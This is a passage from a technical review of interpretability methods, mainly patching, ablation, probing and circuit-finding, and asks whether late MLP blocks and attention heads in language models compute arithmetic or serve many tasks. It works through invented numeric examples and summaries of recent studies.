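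Some researchers remove a component by editing the model's weights so that it no longer writes a certain direction, or anything at all, into the stream. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why this can give a different answer from activation patching. Patching compares a block's contribution on two prompts, whereas ablation compares its contribution on one prompt with no contribution. The difference doesn't come from editing weights, since for a single component this has the same effect as making the matching change to its output during the run.

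Let $d$ again be the score of "42" minus the score of "52". Suppose a block contributes $c$ to $d$ in a run on "17 + 35 =" and $c'$ in a run on "17 + 25 =". If the contributions of later components stay the same, patching the block's output from the second run into the first changes $d$ by $c' - c$, and removing the block's output in the first run changes $d$ by $-c$. Either change can be large while the other is small.

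Khemais constructs a case in which the two methods disagree about every component. Applied to the two sums, it needs two blocks that each contribute −0.5 to $d$ on "17 + 35 =" and 1 on "17 + 25 =", with nothing else affecting $d$:

| Run on "17 + 35 =" | First block | Second block | $d$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 52 |
| First block patched from "17 + 25 =" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 42 |
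| First block removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 52 |

The second block gives the same results because the two blocks are identical. Patching shows that each block can determine the answer by itself, while ablation shows that neither is necessary. Both results are correct, and no component has repaired the effect of an ablation.

Patching and ablation disagree in the opposite way when a block supplies only the task, like the hypothetical block that promotes every capital equally. Patching this block between two questions about capitals has no effect, but removing it changes the answer.

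These results assume that the contributions add up and that the rest of the network stays the same. Khemais also trained small transformers on artificial tasks to see whether the disagreement occurs in practice. In one of them, patching a single site moved the output beyond its value on the source prompt, yet the model still answered most of the relevant inputs correctly with that site's weights ablated.

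### The effect of which positions are patched

An MLP block produces an output at every token position, and the choice of positions can change which layer appears most important. The following invented patching effects are for a swap between "17 + 25 =" and "17 + 35 =":

| MLP block patched | At the second number only | At the last token only | At all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
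| Layer 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer 1, swapping the output at the second number amounts to replacing 25 with 35. By layer 20, attention has already brought the numbers to the last token, so changing the output at their original positions no longer matters. For the same model and prompts, layer 1 has the largest effect if one patches all positions, but layer 20 does if one patches only the last token.

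Stolfo and colleagues measured the late blocks' share only at the last token, so their result reflects the position in the prompt as well as the layers. Mack and colleagues patched all positions in their pronoun experiment, and layer 1 ranked highest.

Mack and colleagues also used the greater-than task. For each task, they edited features only at the MLP layer with the most influence. If they chose that layer by patching all positions, they may have picked an early layer that represents the start year. In GPT-2 Small, late blocks raise the scores of valid years at the last token, and an early layer's high score would not mean that these blocks play no part.

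Ablating a block's weights affects every position, including those of any solved examples in the prompt. If the model then answers "17 + 25 =" wrongly more often, the ablation may have damaged its ability to add the numbers or its ability to infer the task from the examples. Removing the block's output only at the last token would leave the processing of the examples intact.

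## Why importance does not reveal a role

Suppose an ablation correctly measures how much a model depends on a late MLP block to answer "17 + 25 =". The block could still have any of several roles. It might compute 42 from the two numbers, or strengthen a 42 already in the residual stream. It might raise the scores of all numbers, because the answer should be a number. Or it might lower the score of a wrong answer such as "52".

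In this invented example, the intact model scores "42" at 14 and "52" and "the" at 10 each, so "42" leads by 4. Each row shows the scores after removing a block with a different role.

| Role of the removed block | "42" | "52" | "the" | Lead of "42" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes 42 | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Strengthens a 42 already in the stream | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Raises all numbers | 8 | 4 | 10 | −2 |
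| Lowers "52" | 14 | 16 | 10 | −2 |

The lead falls by 6 in every row, so all four blocks are equally important. The separate scores show which block raises all numbers and which lowers "52". They don't distinguish the block that computes the answer from the one that strengthens it, because those two blocks differ only in their inputs.

Researchers often show that a component is important without establishing what it does. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a task in which solved examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Patching showed that MLP layers were critical at certain positions. The paper suggests that attention heads write a "+1" instruction and that later layers, including MLP blocks, carry it out, but leaves analysis of the MLP blocks to future work.

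### Four tests for a role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers tend to treat as one:

- necessity: removing the component harms the behaviour;
- decodability: a simple classifier can read the task or operation from the component's output;
- ablation reversal: putting the component's own clean output back into the same prompt repairs the damage;
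- cross-prompt transfer: moving its output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model switch operations.

The components were attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The tasks came from five families, each with 25 prompts: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control.

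For necessity, Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token. If $\Delta_f$ is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer in family $f$, the head's selectivity for its target family is

$$s = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f$$

Quirke picked the five most selective heads for each model and family, including factual questions, which gave 18 sets. Thirteen were clearly selective, two also did broader damage, and three failed. For example, removing Qwen's five heads for clock times divided the probability by 6.5 on those questions and by at most 1.6 on any other family (drops in log-probability of 1.875 and 0.486).

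A classifier identified the task family from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. It did as well or better with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so being able to decode the task from a head's output is little evidence of whether that head matters.

In ablation reversal, Quirke restored an ablated head's clean output at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens to find out when the model needs the head. For the most selective arithmetic head in Qwen, in layer 23, restoring the output at the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it in the prompt repaired 2%. Removing this head turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, but it did the same to as many as 10.0% of answers in another family. Quirke interprets the head as supporting whatever answer the model is about to give.

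The transfer test used pairs of prompts with the same wording and the same candidate answers but opposite operations, such as finding the largest and the smallest of four numbers. A head passed only if its output changed which answer ranked first, and did so more than several controls did. In one control, the output came from a prompt with the same operation as the receiving prompt but different content. In another, it came from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation. Quirke also inserted random changes of matching size, and reinserted the prompt's own clean output to check that patching alone did no harm.

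These eight heads and sets of heads passed the first three tests, and the damage was repaired mainly at the prompt's tokens, but all eight failed to transfer.

| Model and family | Head or set | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 | same-operation control reached +1.338 |
| Llama, number properties | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 | no effect |
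| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 | wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 | no effect |
| Mistral, dates | top five | 98% | −0.006 | no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | +0.126 | same-operation control had a similar effect |
| Mistral, comparison | top five | 83% | +0.088 | same-answer control had a similar effect |

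The Qwen head shows why the controls matter. Moving its output from an addition of times to a subtraction made the addition's answer more than three times as likely. Moving its output from another subtraction raised that subtraction's answer even more, so the first result does not show that the head transfers addition. The head is in the first layer, so its output probably reflects little more than the words of the prompt, and the patch copied some of those words along with everything they imply.

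A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke took a vector known to carry a comparison task and added it to Qwen's residual stream on prompts that didn't specify the task. Success rose from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. In one of three training runs of a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs had not formed a compact state to transfer.

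The method can move an operation in some settings, but it has not been shown to do so for attention heads in a large model whose prompt already specifies another operation. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, and does not rule out that some component carries a transferable operation. The results do show that necessity, decodability and reversal together don't imply transfer.

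### What the test would need for MLP blocks

Quirke lists MLP blocks among the untested components. The first three tests apply to them almost unchanged, but the transfer test needs different prompts. When both prompts contain the same numbers, the test should give the same result whether the block's output carries "find the largest" or the largest number itself. This matters a great deal for late blocks at the last token, where the model may already have computed the answer.

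The solution is again to vary both the numbers and the operation, for example by copying an MLP block's output from "20 + 15 =" into "60 − 10 =":

| What the copied output carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Only that a number comes next | 50 |
| The operation | 70, from 60 + 10 |
| The two numbers | 5, from 20 − 15 |
| The answer | 35 |

The predictions hold only if later components use the copied information and nothing else overrides it. Both conditions are doubtful for a single late block, because the neighbouring blocks' outputs still support 50 and few layers remain for adding 60 and 10. A researcher would therefore need to patch groups of blocks as well as single ones, and include a case where an MLP output is known to carry an operation. The vector for capital cities in GPT-2 Medium is a candidate, though it failed for most countries.

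Parts of such a test already exist. *Modular Arithmetic* swaps the outputs of single MLP blocks between prompts like "347 + 231 =" and "261 + 512 =", but because both prompts are additions, the swap can't show whether an output carries the operation. Yan patched the whole residual stream, using only pairs in which the model solved both sums. A transfer counted as successful only if the model gave exactly the source prompt's sum, so merely disrupting the original answer was not enough.

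Copying an MLP block's whole output transfers all the information in it. To avoid this, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) estimates which direction in the output represents one variable and adds only the change in that variable. The paper also checks that reinserting an original value does not change the prediction.

To test whether late MLP blocks pass on a signal, *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) replaces the outputs of attention heads in layer 33 while holding the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35 at the values they had without the replacement. If holding them fixed shrinks the heads' effect, some of that effect normally passes through those MLP blocks.

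### Removing a direction without removing the information

A researcher who can read "42" from the stream with a probe might test whether the model needs it by removing the direction that the probe uses. If $h$ is the stream and $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered stream is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the size of a drop in accuracy does not establish whether the model needs the information, because the information is usually still there.

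Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on three tasks: determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones, computing the combined result of a series of permutations, and measuring how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then removed the probe's direction from the stream and trained a new probe on the altered stream. In 58 of 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

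Suppose the residual stream stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it also reads the first copy, but does not change if it reads the second. Since $y$ is still available in both cases, a drop in accuracy only shows which copy the model was using.

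In Jiang's experiments, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third on nested brackets, but by only 0% to 4.9% on the other two tasks. To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction until new probes performed at chance or Jiang had removed 100 directions. On those two tasks, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type. Removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. A researcher who had removed only single directions on those tasks would have concluded that the information was unnecessary.

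In one model, removing 23 directions left new probes at chance, yet the model still solved the task. It may not have needed the information at that layer, or it may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Removal was less complete in larger pretrained models, where probes reached chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 cases. Even complete removal would show only that the model needs the information, not where the model computed it.

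Jiang altered the whole residual stream after a layer rather than the output of an MLP block. But checking with a new probe is also useful after ablating a block's output, because the ablation leaves everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream. If the probe can still read "42", a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model can do without the 42. A large drop doesn't show that the block was the only source of the 42, because the block may have converted an existing 42 into a form that raises the right token's score.

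### Readable steps that the output does not use

A model can also represent the intermediate steps of a calculation without using them to reach its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model has to output

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

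For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the steps are to calculate $16^1 = 16$, divide 255 by 16 to get about 15.9, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing 15 by 16, which is 15. Three separately trained models solved 99.83% of new problems on average.

Linear probes detected these steps in a plausible order. At the token for $D$, probes predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly after the input or first layers. They predicted the quotient $N/B^D$ best at layer 2, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). The final answer was easiest to read near the end of the network, at the output positions. It looks as if the model works through the formula and sends the quotient from the $D$ token to the output.

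Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output positions read from the $D$ token through attention. They took the replacements from problems that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions were reading the quotient, changing $N$ should matter. Replacing 255 with 300, for instance, changes the rounded quotient from 15 to 18 and the answer from 15 to 2.

| Replacement differs in | Original answer kept | Answer changes to the replacement problem's |
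|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore used only the digit position from this token, although the token's stream also contained the quotient. They also depended mostly on early layers. Blocking them from reading the $D$ token in layers 4 to 9 hardly affected accuracy, but doing so in layers 1 to 9 lowered it to 35%.

Another problem was that the probes could decode some of the intermediate steps fairly well even from untrained networks, because the network's structure and the input encoding were enough to make these quantities decodable.

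A wider search found a set of attention connections that kept 93.4% accuracy. In this set, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. The inputs are then combined late, but Darade and Thorat did not examine how. The output positions may still divide and take remainders at that stage, perhaps in their MLP blocks. The experiment rules out only that the $D$ token sends the output positions a finished intermediate result.

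If a model has already computed the final answer, that answer can also hide the model's use of an intermediate step. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests this with a readable sum $a + b$ in a longer calculation. Patching the representation of the final answer changed the prediction to the patched answer in 90% of pairs, while patching $a + b$ with the answer held fixed succeeded in only 0.3%. The finished answer could have overridden the patch, so the researchers removed that answer and patched $a + b$ again, but the effect was still indistinguishable from zero. They patched only one position, so the model might use the sum at another.

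### A proposed role that failed its test

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, researchers assigned a role to late MLP blocks and then tested it. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether a goal, such as cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term, and copied activations at the last token between prompts with opposite answers.

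Copying the whole residual stream had no effect before layer 20 and recovered about 80% of the score difference between "short" and "long" by layer 27. The probability of the wrong answer kept falling until the last layers. Attention outputs mainly raised the probability of the right answer and barely lowered that of the wrong one. By elimination, the researchers proposed that MLP blocks in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the wrong answer.

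They then patched the MLP outputs directly. The largest MLP effect on the score difference was 0.131, compared with 0.308 for attention, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. This difference shows only that MLP blocks have less influence. Their effect on the wrong answer counts against the proposed role. Among the main MLP contributors, the strongest reduction in the wrong answer was 0.121, at layer 27, and when "long" was correct, the blocks in layers 27 and 28 made the wrong answer slightly more likely.

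Two later blocks, in layers 33 and 35, had larger effects, but these don't fit the proposal either. When "short" was correct, the layer 33 block made it more likely and the layer 35 block made it less likely. When "long" was correct, the layer 35 block made "short" more likely. The researchers concluded that the suppression accumulates from many small contributions by both attention and MLP blocks.

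There may not be any suppression of the wrong answer's score at all. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one answer's score lowers the other's probability. In this invented example, four components each add 3 to the score of the right answer, and none changes the score of the wrong one:

| Components patched | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Log-probability, right | Log-probability, wrong |
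|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 | −6.00 | −0.00 |
| One | 11 | 14 | −3.05 | −0.05 |
| All four | 20 | 14 | −0.00 | −6.00 |

Each component seems only to promote the right answer when patched alone, but the components seem to strongly suppress the wrong one when patched together. This resembles the difference between the single-component and whole-stream results in Qwen, although it doesn't explain why the wrong answer's probability fell more slowly when "long" was correct. Measuring each token's score before softmax would show whether any block lowers the wrong answer's score.

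Replacing the outputs of all MLP blocks from layer 28 to 35 at once would test whether they suppress the wrong answer together.

### An order for the tests

For a late MLP block that supposedly computes "42", the tests could come in this order:

1. Remove the block's output and compare the damage on sums with the damage on other tasks. Damage to sums alone rules out a contribution that every task needs.
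2. Restore the output at the last token only. If this repairs the damage, the block's work at other positions cannot explain it.
3. Measure the scores of "42" and its rivals separately. A direct increase in the score of "42" rules out a block that only lowers rivals.
4. Try to read the answer from the block's output, and compare the result with untrained models and randomly chosen components. A clear difference makes it unlikely that the network's structure alone explains the readability.
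5. Copy the output into a prompt with different numbers and a different operation. If the model gives the source's answer and the controls fail to produce the same change, the output carries more than general conditions or the operation.
6. Swap outputs between different sums with the same answer, as in the fixed-answer experiment on GPT-J. If the prediction stays stable, the output is unlikely to carry the two numbers instead of their sum.
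7. Look for the answer in the stream just before the block, with a probe and by copying that stream into another prompt while holding the block's output fixed. If the answer is missing before the block and present after it, the block did not merely pass it on. A failed linear probe alone is not enough.

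## Whether the same late blocks serve different tasks

A late MLP block can be important for completing "17 + 25 =" without being specific to addition, because the model may use it to predict almost any next token. To tell whether it is specific, researchers have to compare how much disrupting the block impairs different tasks. Stolfo and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-J and found that the late blocks mattered much more for arithmetic than for number retrieval or factual questions. Later comparisons cover more tasks and models, and their results depend heavily on whether the researchers removed whole blocks, single neurons or attention heads.

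### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks:

- additions of two-digit numbers;
- Boolean logic, such as "true and (false or true)";
- the name-prediction task on which others had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small;
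- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt;
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

They searched for circuits twice, once among components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once among the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

Patching so many units one by one would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects with two methods. The first is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Let $a_c(x)$ be the activation of unit $c$ on the original prompt, and $a_c(x')$ its activation on an altered prompt with a different answer. The unit's score is

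$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_c}$$

where $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The derivative gives the rate at which $L$ changes with the unit's activation, and the method averages it over $m = 5$ inputs on a straight line between the two prompts. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same kind of difference by a modified gradient, with rules meant to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next.

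The altered prompts keep the format of the originals but change details such as the numbers in an addition or the order of options in a multiple-choice question. A unit that only signals that a number comes next should therefore score close to zero. But the scores add up effects at all token positions, so early MLP blocks that process the changed numbers can also score highly.

### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

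For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the top $K$% of units by score, with $K = 10$ in the main experiments. Call this set $C_i$ for example $i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least $P$% of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

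Suppose three examples have the sets {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. At $P = 50$, the circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the sets, so reuse is 67%.

High reuse doesn't show that the circuit does the task. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy on addition, the colour questions and ARC was still near chance.

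They therefore measured necessity as well. On 200 new examples, they set the circuit's outputs to zero and compared the accuracy with that after removing a random control set, which was supposed to have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

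The third measure compares tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, in percentage points, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 90 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 89 points on average. The gap is 1 point, so addition depends on the other circuits almost as much as on the addition circuit.

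### Components recur across tasks, neurons mostly don't

The results for the two kinds of unit were almost opposite, as the table shows for $K = 10$ and $P = 50$. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other columns give averages. The last column shows the results of repeating the specificity test with mean ablation instead of zeros.

| Unit and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
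|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Different examples of a task mostly involve the same components, but removing another task's components hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. The 5.4-point gap with RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points; in the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are far more specific, but they cover only a small part of what matters for any single example.

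The component circuits also overlap heavily. Li and Subramani measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With EAP-IG, the index for two different tasks averaged 0.56. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and name prediction were identical.

By contrast, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their members, and 0.23 means about 37%. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so it is risky to treat either method's circuit as the set of components that performs addition.

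Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. This suggests that tasks can depend on different neurons within the same MLP blocks. It fits the result for layer 19 of GPT-J, where the most important output coordinates for arithmetic and for factual questions overlapped no more than expected by chance.

### How much of the model the circuits contain

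MLP blocks make up 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but between 26% and 49% of its EAP-IG circuits. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks account for 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits on average. This may be partly because an MLP block is a much larger unit than an attention head, so changing its output can have a larger effect. The circuits lie mostly in later layers, although EAP-IG includes more early components than RelP does.

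Circuit size matters for the specificity test. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the one in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28, along with 29 attention heads. Removing so much of a model probably ruins its performance on almost any task. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to its minimum, the accuracy gap between the two removals is zero, even if one circuit matters more to the task.

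The control set can't match the number of MLP blocks in such circuits either. A random set drawn from outside the Gemma circuit can include at most two MLP blocks, and one drawn from outside the Llama circuit can't include any. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the loss of MLP blocks in general.

Smaller component circuits were sometimes more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. In the two Gemma models, it consisted of two MLP blocks, mostly from the last few layers, which the other tasks' circuits rarely included. At the same limit, nearly all the other circuits had more of their components in early and middle layers. Unlike the main results at 10%, these results are some evidence that certain late MLP blocks matter especially for addition.

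Addition also stood out in another experiment. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. They required these components to appear in every example of the task, not just half. For most tasks, removing these components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. Removing addition's components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks.

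In Llama-3.2-3B, at least some of these exclusive components must be MLP blocks, because nearly every addition example involved all 28 blocks, while examples of the other tasks involved 17 to 22 on average. But Li and Subramani removed components at every token position, so the exclusive ones may include early blocks that process the numbers themselves.

### What the shared components might do

All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks, half the model's total, and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined only the heads. One, in layer 4, directs 76% of its attention from the last token to the start-of-text marker, and may do little that depends on the prompt.

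A shared component can still carry different information in each task. For example, one attention head in layer 15 directs 34% of its attention to the digits in additions, 47% to the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in name prediction. It seems to collect whatever the task is about. Shared MLP blocks could similarly transform whatever information attention supplies, although nobody tested this here.

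The mean ablation check used replacement values averaged over altered prompts from the task under test, so for addition it removed only what is specific to one sum. Across components, the accuracy drops under mean ablation and zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97, and the specificity gaps stayed small. So most of the damage from zero ablation doesn't seem to come from zero being an unusual value, or from losing a signal that the text is an addition.

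The shared components therefore seem to carry instance-specific information in several tasks. For early MLP blocks, however, this information may be only the words and numbers of the prompt. Ablating the late blocks separately at the last token would show whether they, too, are equally necessary for all six tasks.

### Why few neurons recur

Particular neurons could still perform addition even though a typical task's circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter in each example, because the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would lead to low reuse across examples. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 should matter for "90 + 75 =" but not for "17 + 25 =". It would matter in fewer than half of all examples, so Li and Subramani's circuit would leave it out even though it helps the model add.

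The cut-off also matters. At 10%, it selects about 24,000 of Gemma 2 2B's neurons per example, and many of these probably have small effects whose ranking varies by chance. However, reuse was also much lower for neurons than for components at the other cut-offs, which ranged from 1% to 30%.

Circuit size may also explain part of the difference in specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit has about 2,200 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. Removing a component circuit takes out a much larger share of the model. When Li and Subramani raised the cut-off for neurons from 10% to 30%, the circuits grew and the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG. Neurons still look like the better unit for separating tasks, but a fair comparison would remove equal shares of the model's MLP computation.

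Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions out of thousands. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Addition accounted for most of this difference, with 41% reuse for features and 4% for neurons. A single feature may combine signals that the model spreads over many neurons, and so apply to more sums.

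The features common to many examples of a task may not include those that determine the answer. In name prediction, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while different features select the name in each case.

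### Attention heads for particular tasks

A study of attention heads by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, appears at first to contradict these results. They found that removing as few as five heads can severely damage a model's performance at mathematics while leaving other abilities almost intact. They tested three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

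Their method doesn't require a separate test for each head. In every run, they set a random 1% to 5% of the heads to zero and measured accuracy. They then fitted the equation

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing removed, and each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were missing in one run. The unknowns $x$ are the effects of the individual heads, and $\epsilon$ covers everything that a simple sum of effects can't explain. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 runs are far too few to determine every value of $x$. The method, called compressed sensing, gets around this by assuming that only a few heads matter and favouring solutions in which most effects are zero.

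Removing the five most important heads for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 22.8 to 60.5 points across the six models, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. Removing the five most important heads for programming lowered accuracy on programming problems by 6.9 to 49.0 points and the general average by at most 3.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of the mathematics heads with averages did about as much damage as replacing them with zeros. Removing five random heads from that model lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points.

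The exact list of five is less reliable than these results suggest. With 100 runs on GSM8K, the method found only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues removed each head separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, in layers 15 and 16, caused most of the damage.

Those two heads also help reconcile the studies. They match the heads that, according to Nikankin and colleagues, bring the second and first numbers to the last token. Removing them would leave the late MLP blocks without the numbers needed for the sum. The model can answer multiple-choice science questions without these heads, but may still depend on the same MLP blocks to do so. A task can therefore depend on its own attention heads while sharing MLP blocks with other tasks.

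The researchers also removed different amounts of each model and chose what to remove differently. Bair and colleagues' five heads are at most 1% of the heads in any of these models. Li and Subramani's main circuits included up to 10% of all components for each example, and these were mostly or partly whole MLP blocks. Bair and colleagues also excluded a few "universal" heads, which affect many tasks. Removing one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, programming scores by 63.4 and general benchmark scores by 37.9. Li and Subramani kept components of this kind in their circuits.

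Task-specific heads don't make a complete circuit. When Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most others, performance was poor. They didn't remove any MLP blocks, so their results can't show whether those blocks are task-specific. Some heads that look specific to a subject may instead be specific to a format. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, removing a single head reduced accuracy to about chance on both multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

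### Layers whose importance changes with the task

Whole layers can also matter more for one task than for another. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed one layer at a time, including both its attention and its MLP block. They defined the relevance of layer $l$ as

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\, 0)}{\max(A - r,\, 0)}$$

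where $A$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without the layer, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 75% to 50% on questions with four options, its relevance is 0.5, because the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

In OLMo, removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset. In Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Other layers were important on almost every dataset. Removing layer 16 of OLMo, for example, lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets.

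He et al. had earlier concluded that a layer's importance depends little on the task. They measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, not how much accuracy falls without that layer. Hinostroza et al. show that these two measures can differ greatly, because later layers may amplify a small change. In OLMo, layer 16 barely changes the stream's direction.

They also tested how well a layer's importance on one dataset predicts its importance on others. They removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B, choosing the least relevant parts according to different datasets, and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

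| Data used to choose what to remove | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| A mixture of all eight benchmarks | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 63.2% | 44.8% |
| C4, a collection of web text | 50.2% | 28.5% |

Choosing which parts to remove using only ARC Easy worked almost as well on average as using all eight benchmarks. Many tasks therefore depend on similar parts of the model, but the low score on MMLU shows that ARC Easy is a poor guide to some of the others. The C4 result is evidence against the idea that important layers only serve next-token prediction in general. If that were true, the parts that matter least for ordinary web text would also matter least for the benchmarks, but removing them did much more harm to benchmark performance.

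None of these experiments isolates the MLP blocks, because removing a layer also removes its attention. Hinostroza and colleagues also found during pruning that a block's importance can change after other layers are removed. Their results are evidence that tasks depend on layers to different degrees, not that any layer is reserved for one task.

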